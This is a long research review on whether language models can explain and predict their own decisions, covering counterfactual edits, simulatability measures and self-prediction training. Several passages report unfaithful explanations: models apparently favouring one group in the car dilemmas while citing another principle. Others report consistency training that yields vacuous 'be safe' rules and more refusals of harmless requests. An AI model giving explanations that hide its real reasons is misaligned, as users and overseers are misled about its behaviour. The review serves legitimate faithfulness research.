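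### Does training reward self-prediction?

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem arises because training never rewards a model for accurately predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text that mostly describes the outside world, and later training rewards good answers, including correct solutions to maths and programming problems.

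The suggestion fits the finding that models that were stronger overall weren't clearly better at this task. Evidence from newer models also supports it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways under different conditions. For example, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of a range of exam subjects. The twelve test entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

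The correlation between the models' predictions and their measured behaviour (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship) averaged 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well (0.28). The three newest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar argue that neither pretraining nor training on people's preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

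This result supports the suggestion only indirectly, because it concerns a rate of behaviour across many conversations rather than the answer to one question about a house. The lack of incentive may not be the whole explanation, since models learn many things that nobody set out to reward. The claim that training never rewards self-prediction may also be too strong. An agent carrying out a long task will choose better methods if it can tell which ones it is likely to get wrong, so training for success on such tasks could reward some self-knowledge as a side effect.

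The model's changes were consistently too small, probably because the request heavily emphasised making the smallest change and included a formula for calculating it. The formula gave the model something definite to minimise, whereas the condition that the answer must change gave it nothing to calculate. A lack of self-knowledge doesn't explain the pattern either, because a model that merely didn't know where its boundary was should sometimes change too much and sometimes too little.

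The experiments with tables can't show whether incentives are the cause, because all seven models had ordinary training. Testing this directly would require rewarding models for self-prediction and measuring whether it improves, as Karvonen and colleagues did for predictions about edited prompts.

### Are the tables too simple?

Real loan decisions depend on more than age and education, and real users rarely ask for an answer that minimises Gower's distance, so one could reasonably object that we can't learn much from these tables. Mayne and colleagues reply that the simplicity makes it possible to measure the true smallest change, and should also make the task easier. If models can't find their own decision boundary with two to four features, they will probably struggle more with many.

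DeepSeek-R1 32B allows a rough comparison, since both teams tested it and the income table is a simplified version of the census records that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used. On the table with two features, when the request didn't specifically ask for the smallest change, the model's validity was 89%, compared with 34% on the fuller census records. This agrees with the reply. But Gemma 2 27B scored close to 100% in both studies, and the two teams worded their requests differently, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

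A study of a newer model gives better evidence that additional features cause problems. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows without tools. They varied the number of columns by mixing the original columns in random proportions. Of the nine methods they compared, only Claude became less accurate as the number of columns grew. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label. Extra columns reduced its accuracy even when they added no new information, as when the researchers spread the information from two columns over as many as 64.

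That experiment tested whether the model could learn a pattern from examples, not whether it could predict its own answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki also ran a test closer to self-explanation. On 20 two-feature tasks, they asked Claude to label points and state the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied.

| Tasks | Claude's labels | Claude's stated rule |
|---|---|---|
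| 6 | Matched the true pattern | Matched the true pattern |
| 4 | Largely matched the true pattern | Did not match |
| 10 | Did not match | Did not match |

In four of the ten tasks that Claude handled well, it stated a plausible rule that would have produced different labels from the ones it gave. It is unclear whether the stated rule and the labels agreed in the other ten tasks, because the researchers compared each with the true pattern and judged the match by eye.

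Claude's labels on these tasks matched those of simple methods that label a point by its nearest examples about 91% of the time. If the model was doing something similar, a simple rule about the two features was the wrong kind of description. Either way, this 2026 model could misdescribe its own boundary even with only two features, so the earlier results are less likely to be peculiar to older models.

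The reply is weaker for ordinary text, where more features don't always make the smallest change harder to find, because some decisions depend on one plain fact. If a model rejects a résumé for lacking a required licence, adding the licence may be both the obvious edit and the smallest one. Nearly every feature in the tables is a matter of degree, so the model has to find a threshold. The tests may therefore be more informative about decisions based on amounts, such as loans and medical risk scores, than about decisions based on clear requirements.

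A similar trade-off seems to appear in text. Kalyvas and colleagues got smaller but less successful edits from the largest Qwen models when they used rationale-based prompting. However, that prompt restricted which words a model could change, while the table prompts let it change any feature, so the two trade-offs may have different causes.

### When a large change is still useful

Mayne and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective at best and misleading at worst. "Misleading" fits the small changes that failed to alter the model's prediction. For example, a patient may take a drug because a model's explanation indicates that slightly lower blood pressure would mean low risk, then find that the model's assessment hasn't changed.

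"Ineffective" seems too harsh for many of the large changes that worked, since the explanations proposing them are still true of the model. A person who wants to be confident of a different decision may be better off with a target well past the boundary than one just across it, where a small difference in wording or a measurement error could reverse the result. The drawback is unnecessary effort, which is minor if the advice is to add a missing document to an application but serious if it is to spend four more years at university.

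People don't naturally give the smallest change when they explain a mistake, either. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 47 computer science students to edit images that a program had labelled wrongly so that it would label them correctly. The students added rotor blades to a sketch of a helicopter that the program had labelled a mushroom. Standard search methods changed a few pixels, often so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference.

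Delaney and colleagues had 42 students edit handwritten digits and told half of them to make the smallest changes they could. Those students made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than the search methods made. People tended to turn an image into a clear example of the correct category, and the program was more certain about these images than about those from the search methods. The study didn't test whether anyone learned more from the larger edits, but it suggests that a clear example of the other category is a natural way to explain a decision, and that people don't always want the smallest change.

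By that standard, Llama's answer of a bachelor's degree and an age between 30 and 50 reasonably describes someone the model expects to earn more than $50,000. The largest house in the table is a less helpful answer because it is the same for almost any cheap house, so the owner learns nothing specific to their house. When all four features change at once, the owner also can't tell whether changing the floor area alone would have been enough.

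A single large change can also mislead people into assuming that going further in the same direction is safe. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank's model that would approve an applicant who worked more hours, but refuse the same applicant if the hours rose further. A single valid change doesn't show where such reversals occur, and the income table probably has some, since a model may expect people to earn more in middle age than in their twenties or nineties.

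Wachter and colleagues were concerned that the closest counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change, and that concern applies here too. In the heart disease table, making the patient five years younger has a Gower's distance of 0.025, while lowering their blood pressure by one step of 10 has a distance of 0.036. If either would change the model's answer, the minimal explanation is the one that lowers the patient's age. The smallest change among the things the patient can change would be more useful to them.

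Anyone who can query the model can find that change without relying on the model's self-knowledge. For example, the largest permitted floor area might alter the verdict on a 500-square-foot house. If the verdict changes only once as the area increases, a binary search over the 19 larger sizes will find where it changes in at most five queries. If the verdict might change back and forth, testing all 19 sizes would still take little compute.

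## Whether self-explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers

A model that writes a changed input must choose what to change and by how much, then predict its own answer to the result. Another kind of test requires much less of the model. The model explains its answer in ordinary words, someone else chooses a related question, and an observer, either a person or another language model, uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer that question.

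Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that explains a decision by mentioning that it doesn't consider gender or race. An observer would then expect the same decision if the applicant's gender changed, and could check this by running the model on the altered application. The explanation helps if it makes the observer's predictions more accurate, even if it doesn't identify a change that would reverse the decision.

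### Convincing explanations that did not predict better

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of the test and applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

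Chen and colleagues had language models write questions related to each explanation. People then judged which answer the explanation implied for each question, and set aside questions the explanation didn't settle. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being tested gave the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, where guessing would be right about half the time, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4.

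People also rated how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02). Different people's ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings can't explain this result. The Casablanca explanation, for example, is factually correct and sensible, but it misleads the reader about what GPT-4 will answer next. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more predictive.

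### Measuring what an explanation adds

Precision doesn't show how much of the observer's success comes from the explanation. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered yes about the BLT might have made the same prediction about pork belly. *Simulatability gain* allows for this by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

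Suppose an observer sees a model's answer to one question, predicts its answers to 100 related questions, and gets 70 right. After also seeing the model's explanation, the observer corrects 14 of the 30 mistakes but makes 5 new ones, and so gets 79 right. The net gain of 9 percentage points does not show that the explanation also turned 5 correct predictions into wrong ones.

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points. The *normalised* gain therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

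normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. An observer who improved from 90% to 93% would have the same gain. A value of 100% means the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative value means they made it worse.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

The normalised version comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Harry Mayne, who led the experiments with small tables, also co-wrote this paper, but its results were much more favourable to the models. The study covers six models from Qwen 3, four from Gemma 3, three from the GPT-5 family, three from Claude 4.5 and two from Gemini 3.

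Six of the datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features. The models used them to predict heart disease, diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a savings account. The seventh dataset is a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed.

The researchers found related cases in the tables by grouping numbers into bands, such as ages 25 to 54, and looking for other rows that differed from the original in at most two features. They made sure each set included both true outcomes. Using real rows avoids impossible combinations. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. The car dilemmas don't come from a table, so a program generated those pairs.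 The final test had 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

Five observer models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) each predicted the model's answers with and without the explanation. The table gives results for seven of the 18 models, averaged over the observers. The last column is the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong even with the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (points) | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
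|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 18% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' other answers on average. The highest normalised gain was 37%, for Gemma 3 4B. But observers still got almost one answer in five wrong after reading the explanation, even for the models they predicted best.

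Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate how well a perfect observer could do. The normalised gain could have reached 78% for Qwen 3 32B, about twice the actual figure, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Inconsistent answers therefore explain less than half of the shortfall.

The normalised gain also varied widely by dataset. Averaged over the models, it was 43% on diabetes and only 6% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made the observers' predictions worse, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

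The gain also depends on the observer. The three open observers improved by 11 or 12 points, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by only about 5, because they were already right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations. A small gain may also mean that the observer ignored a useful explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models as observers of text classifiers and found that explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. They suspect that the observers mostly solve the classification task themselves, which fits the finding that explanations helped most clearly when the task was hard.

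### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible paragraph about heart disease might help an observer predict the model's other answers. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used at most three models from each family and excluded observers related to the models involved. The table shows normalised gains.

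| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful than other models' in every family, but other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where a model's own explanations led to only about one more correct prediction per hundred.

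One case shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the related case, the saleswoman had a postgraduate education and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

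*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets the overall difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. The reasoning that some models write before they answer could explain part of the advantage, but not all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and the advantage remained when the researchers switched reasoning off in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also suggest that models may have learnt facts about themselves in training, which would not require them to inspect a decision as they make it.

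An even simpler possibility is that a model gives fairly consistent weight to the same factors. If GPT-5.2 treats time at the company as important whenever it assesses an employee, that factor will affect its first prediction, its explanation and its answer in the next case. The explanation will then help an observer even if the model has no record of how it reached the first answer.

The comparison also doesn't show how well an informed outsider could do, because the other models were explaining their own answers and hadn't studied the decisions of the model that the observers had to predict. Training experiments can give an outsider evidence about those decisions, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-explanation in such a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from a wider range of studies that privileged access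 is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

### Explanations that left every observer wrong

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 13% to 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen and Gemma models and in about 6% to 9% for the larger and proprietary models they list. The label is a little too strong, because the count can include explanations that merely failed to correct observers who were already wrong.

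In one of the car dilemmas, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people outside the car. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and had justified the first by appealing to a principle against actively causing harm.

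Both models seem to have preferred to save the women without admitting it, though each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. In another dilemma with evenly matched groups, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. Running both versions many times would distinguish a preference from chance. Either way, the rule against swerving did not determine the models' choices.

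Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her job. Its explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but when the woman was instead Black and divorced, with all other details the same, the model predicted that she didn't earn more than $50,000. Because both details changed at once, this case doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

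Cases where every observer is wrong don't seem to reflect a general habit of hiding social bias. In the income dataset, changing race, sex or age made such cases no more likely, while changing education made them roughly one and a half times as likely. The models apparently had difficulty explaining how they used education, a factor plainly relevant to income that they had no reason to hide.

### Human observers and reworded questions

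All five observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B for yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, and used seven methods to produce related questions. Three of these consisted of asking one of the models to write a follow-up. The other four made a specific kind of change:

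- Replacing a key term, as when "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Changing a word of quantity or degree, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- Adding relevant facts to the question.
- Reversing an assumption behind the original answer. One question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the new version supposed that someone had altered them to the size, shape and weight of pins.

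Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two language models used as judges, and by about 15 points for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. These gains look far larger than those in the 18-model study, but much of the improvement came from the judges guessing more often. The judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error.

For example, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-ups written by GPT-3.5 rose from 49% to 69%, counting the questions it declined as wrong. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 59% to 80%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 83% to 87%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 79%. The explanations still helped, but by about half as much as the published measure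 indicates.

The gain also depended heavily on how the questions changed. With the same judge and the same type of explanation from GPT-4, the gain was 23 points when a word of quantity or degree changed and 1 point when the new question included extra facts. Even without an explanation, GPT-4.1 was willing to guess on 96% of the questions with extra facts, and its accuracy was 82%, so the explanation had little to add. The choice of questions can make the same type of explanation look valuable or nearly worthless.

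People's accuracy improved much less than the model judges'. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers and had to choose yes or no every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 15 answers in 700, which could be due to chance. The change ranged from a 2-point fall to a 6-point rise, depending on the type of question. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as model judges, but it is more worrying that people's average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale with so little gain in accuracy.

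The language models weren't good substitutes for the volunteers, either. The judge and the volunteers made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions they both answered. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

How much an explanation helps can also depend on whether the model writes it before or after answering. In a follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written afterward.

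Much of that reasoning was useful because it contained facts about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24 points, but it also raised its accuracy at predicting the other models by 18 points. For the Qwen 3 models in the 18-model study, the explanations given to users helped more than the reasoning, which was about five times as long, so neither form is always better.

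Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the models' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

### Why the same models could fail to find the smallest change

An explanation can improve predictions without identifying the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an observer has to predict whether the hypothetical model, which ignores degrees and offers an interview to anyone with at least 5 years of experience, will interview each of ten similar applicants. The observer has already seen the model reject someone with 2 years of experience and explain that the applicant had too little experience and that the degree made no difference.

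Five of the ten have a different degree but still only 2 years of experience, and the observer correctly expects rejections. Three have 10 years, and the observer correctly expects interviews. The last two have 4 years, and the observer wrongly expects interviews. The observer gets eight out of ten right without learning that the threshold is 5. If the model can't identify the threshold either, it might respond to a request for the smallest sufficient edit by changing 2 years to 4, and the edit would fail.

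This resembles the results with small tables, where large changes nearly always worked and small ones usually failed. Thresholds also mattered less in the observer tests because ages and other numbers were grouped into broad bands, whereas the income table listed every age from 17 to 96. The observer was also given a specific case to judge, so neither the observer nor the model had to search for one near the decision boundary.

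The observers' mistakes suggest that explanations helped largely by showing which differences didn't matter. Without an explanation, the observers too often predicted that the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The other observers improved in the same way, though GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved less.

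For gpt-oss-20b, false alarms fell by 17.2 points and overall accuracy rose by 10.9. The drop in false alarms would account for the entire gain if the model's answer stayed the same in about 63% of the pairs, because 0.634 × 17.2 = 10.9. If the answer stayed the same more often than that, gpt-oss-20b must have become worse at recognising the cases where it did change, which matter most for a counterfactual explanation.

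Hong and Roth's volunteers had similar trouble. They did worst on questions that reversed an assumption behind the original answer, getting 36% right before they saw the explanation and 40% after. GPT-4's explanation of the bowling question lists differences between Oscars and pins, including their shapes and weights. A reader can't tell from it whether GPT-4 would change its answer if the shapes and weights were the same, or keep it because people don't bowl at awards ceremonies.

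Newer models may also account for part of the contrast. The small-table experiments used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, none of which are among the 18 models in the later study. Researchers could measure how much the two abilities differ by asking one model, for the same rows of the same table, both to explain its decisions in words and to write the smallest change that would alter each decision.

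## Training models to predict how a change would affect their answers

When Mayne and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers before it proposed a change, its success rate barely rose. Other researchers have instead tried to train models to make such predictions. They run a model on a prompt, remove or edit part of the prompt, run the model again and record whether the answer changed. They then train the model to predict that result from only the original prompt and a description of the edit. The labels are reliable because they come from the model's observed answers.

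### Removing a planted hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and added a line such as "Hint: A" to each, naming one of the four options at random. Qwen3-8B answered every question with and without the hint. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen.

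| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Answer without the hint correct | Whole prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 71.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 35.3% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers chose prompts so that the hint would change roughly half of the answers. When the hint did change the answer, it named the correct new answer in only 10.3% of cases. Its overall score was 8.9%, but a model that always predicted "no change" and named its current answer would have been right whenever the hint made no difference. Untrained Qwen therefore probably also had trouble putting its predictions in the required form.

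The labels described Qwen before training, and training can change how a model answers ordinary questions, so the trained copy was, strictly speaking, predicting the original Qwen's behaviour rather than its own. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that explaining the original model is more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation.

### A large gain with hints and a small one without

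In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, rather than a direct prediction. They worked mainly with Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In one of their two settings, the prompt contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.

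If the simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning becomes an example to imitate. If not, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading version less likely. The model can keep following professors' opinions as long as it says in its reasoning when it does.

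This training raised the simulator's score on cues by about 35 points. Describing the test to the models in the prompt, or letting them reason for longer, helped less. Training raised the score by only about 2 points in the other setting, where a language model wrote questions related to the original benchmark question, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or a mineral mixture with a gas mixture.

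The two gains are on different scales. For cues, Hase and Potts used the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed)

Suppose a simulator detects 25% of the influential cues and correctly dismisses 95% of the others. Its G-mean is √(0.25 × 0.95), or 49%. If training raises detection to 75%, the G-mean rises to 84%, a gain of about 36 points. If 16% of cues influence the answer, the average for gpt-oss-120b on the cues reserved for testing, the same improvement raises ordinary accuracy only from 84% to 92%. The 35-point gain was in G-mean and the 2-point gain on related questions was in ordinary accuracy, so the gap between the two settings is probably narrower than those figures suggest.

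The gap is still likely to be real. The reasoning needs only one sentence mentioning a cue to reveal its influence, but a related question may depend on facts that the original reasoning didn't need to include. The researchers also chose related questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, which made the simulator's task harder.

The models were trained on cues that recommended an answer, and their improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against one. They may have learned to acknowledge a familiar kind of influence without getting much better at describing influences in general.

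### When the model changes during training

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined the problem that training labels describe an earlier version of the model. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered prompts with and without a cue, and turned each pair of answers into a correct explanation, such as "the response would change to B". They then trained the model on these explanations while discouraging it from changing its ordinary answers. After training, they tested the model on held-out prompts to see whether its explanations matched its new behaviour or the original model's.

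The training minimised this quantity:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

In the first term, q is a question about removing the cue and e is the recorded explanation. The term shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to e. The second term compares p₀, the original model's probabilities for an ordinary answer, with p, the trained model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model chose A over B 80% of the time, the divergence would be 0.09 for a trained model that chose A 60% of the time and 0.83 for one that chose A 20% of the time. The weight λ, normally 1, sets how much the second term counts.

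The researchers trained a separate model for each of three tasks:

- The first used MMLU questions with a hint, as in the earlier experiment.
- The second used nearly 25,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue was an instruction that framed the story as someone else's, and the model predicted whether its verdict would change without it.
- The third used harmless and harmful requests. The cue described the user's role, such as a sex education teacher or an assistant at a children's homework club, and the model predicted whether it would refuse or comply without that description.

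Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted somewhat, so some labels no longer described it correctly. Suppose the original Qwen answered A with a hint and B without it. The label would be that removing the hint changes the answer to B, which is wrong for the trained model if it answers B both times. Where the two models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Across the whole hint task, about 88% of its explanations matched its own behaviour and 78.5% matched the original model's.

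The model's explanations followed its own behaviour, which is surprising because the training never rewarded it for departing from the labels. The new behaviour might have been easier to explain, so Guo and colleagues tested this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the trained model. The copy's explanations matched the trained model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, which counts against that possibility.

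Without the penalty on drift, the result reversed, and explanations matched the original model better than the trained one. During training on the hint task, the model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, in about 86% of cases when the penalty was applied and about 54% when it wasn't. The researchers suspected that explanations match the trained model better only if the labels remain mostly true of it as it changes. When they corrupted some of the labels, this effect appeared if at least 70% were true of the current model and disappeared at 60%.

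However, that account is incomplete. The effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama's and Qwen's correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Accuracy about the model's own behaviour did fall, from 88% to 69%. Faster training also strengthened the effect while increasing the drift, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

In another test, they taught the model to answer nonsense science questions without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. The model trained only on ordinary hint questions did no better than chance at predicting the new model's behaviour, so the new model must have drawn on its new behaviour to make its predictions.

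### Do answering and explaining use the same parts of the model?

Guo and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word in a prompt. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another to find out what they affect.

The researchers paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to the first question but not the second. They copied the activations for one word at one layer from the first question into the second, and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards its answer to the first question, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). They then did the same while the model was explaining the effect of the hint, and repeated this for many words and layers.

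The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. In the model trained with the penalty, the places where patching strongly affected the answer were usually also where it strongly affected the explanation. This suggests that training with the penalty led the model to reuse some of the processing behind its answer when explaining it.

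Some overlap is unsurprising because the model has to read the same question and hint for both tasks, so the difference between the models is more informative than the figure of 0.89 alone. The pattern was less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint. In that case, patching moved the answer and the explanation together in one direction but not the other, and the researchers don't know why.

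### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when the rules it stated matched its behaviour. They could resolve a mismatch by training the rules, the behaviour or both. When they trained only the rules about refusing requests, the model refused 92% of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse, up from 36%. Training only the behaviour reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to about 10%.

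A model can earn a reward for consistency in undesirable ways. The model often drifted towards saying that its principle was to "be safe", which fits almost any response and so predicts very little. The researchers needed more structured questions and extra rewards to prevent this. Training the behaviour to match an explanation also makes the explanation true without teaching the model anything about its earlier decisions, so this kind of success isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

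### Edits to real conversations

Planted hints are limited because the model only has to look for a known kind of cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for causes in ordinary conversations. It samples many responses to real users' prompts. An investigating model then picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the investigating model's conclusion.

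In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code that included a function called randomNum, which multiplied a random fraction by "max", rounded down and added "min". Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led Gemma to describe a range between a minimum and a maximum, regardless of what the code did.

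The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. Renaming the parameters reduced the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. Adding a comment that explained what "max" and "min" really did reduced it by about 14 points, so a claim about that edit would be false.

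They trained two models to answer yes or no to such claims about their own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, while the larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, investigated itself. Any improvement in the larger model therefore could not have come from a stronger model's investigations. They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user gave an opinion about a Reddit story before asking for a verdict. In the other, the prompt contained a cue about the answer to an exam question. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated from the published error rates. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. Guessing would score 50%.

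| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both tests. The larger model's scores are low partly because it rarely answered yes. On the Reddit stories, it identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict, but it never reported a change that hadn't happened.

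This is better evidence of a general skill than success on the same kind of hint used in training. Both models also improved on new investigations, including some based on simulated risky situations instead of real conversations. They distinguished true claims from false ones in these investigations about as well as Opus 4.8. But Opus was reading the conversations from the outside, so matching its performance doesn't require special self-knowledge.

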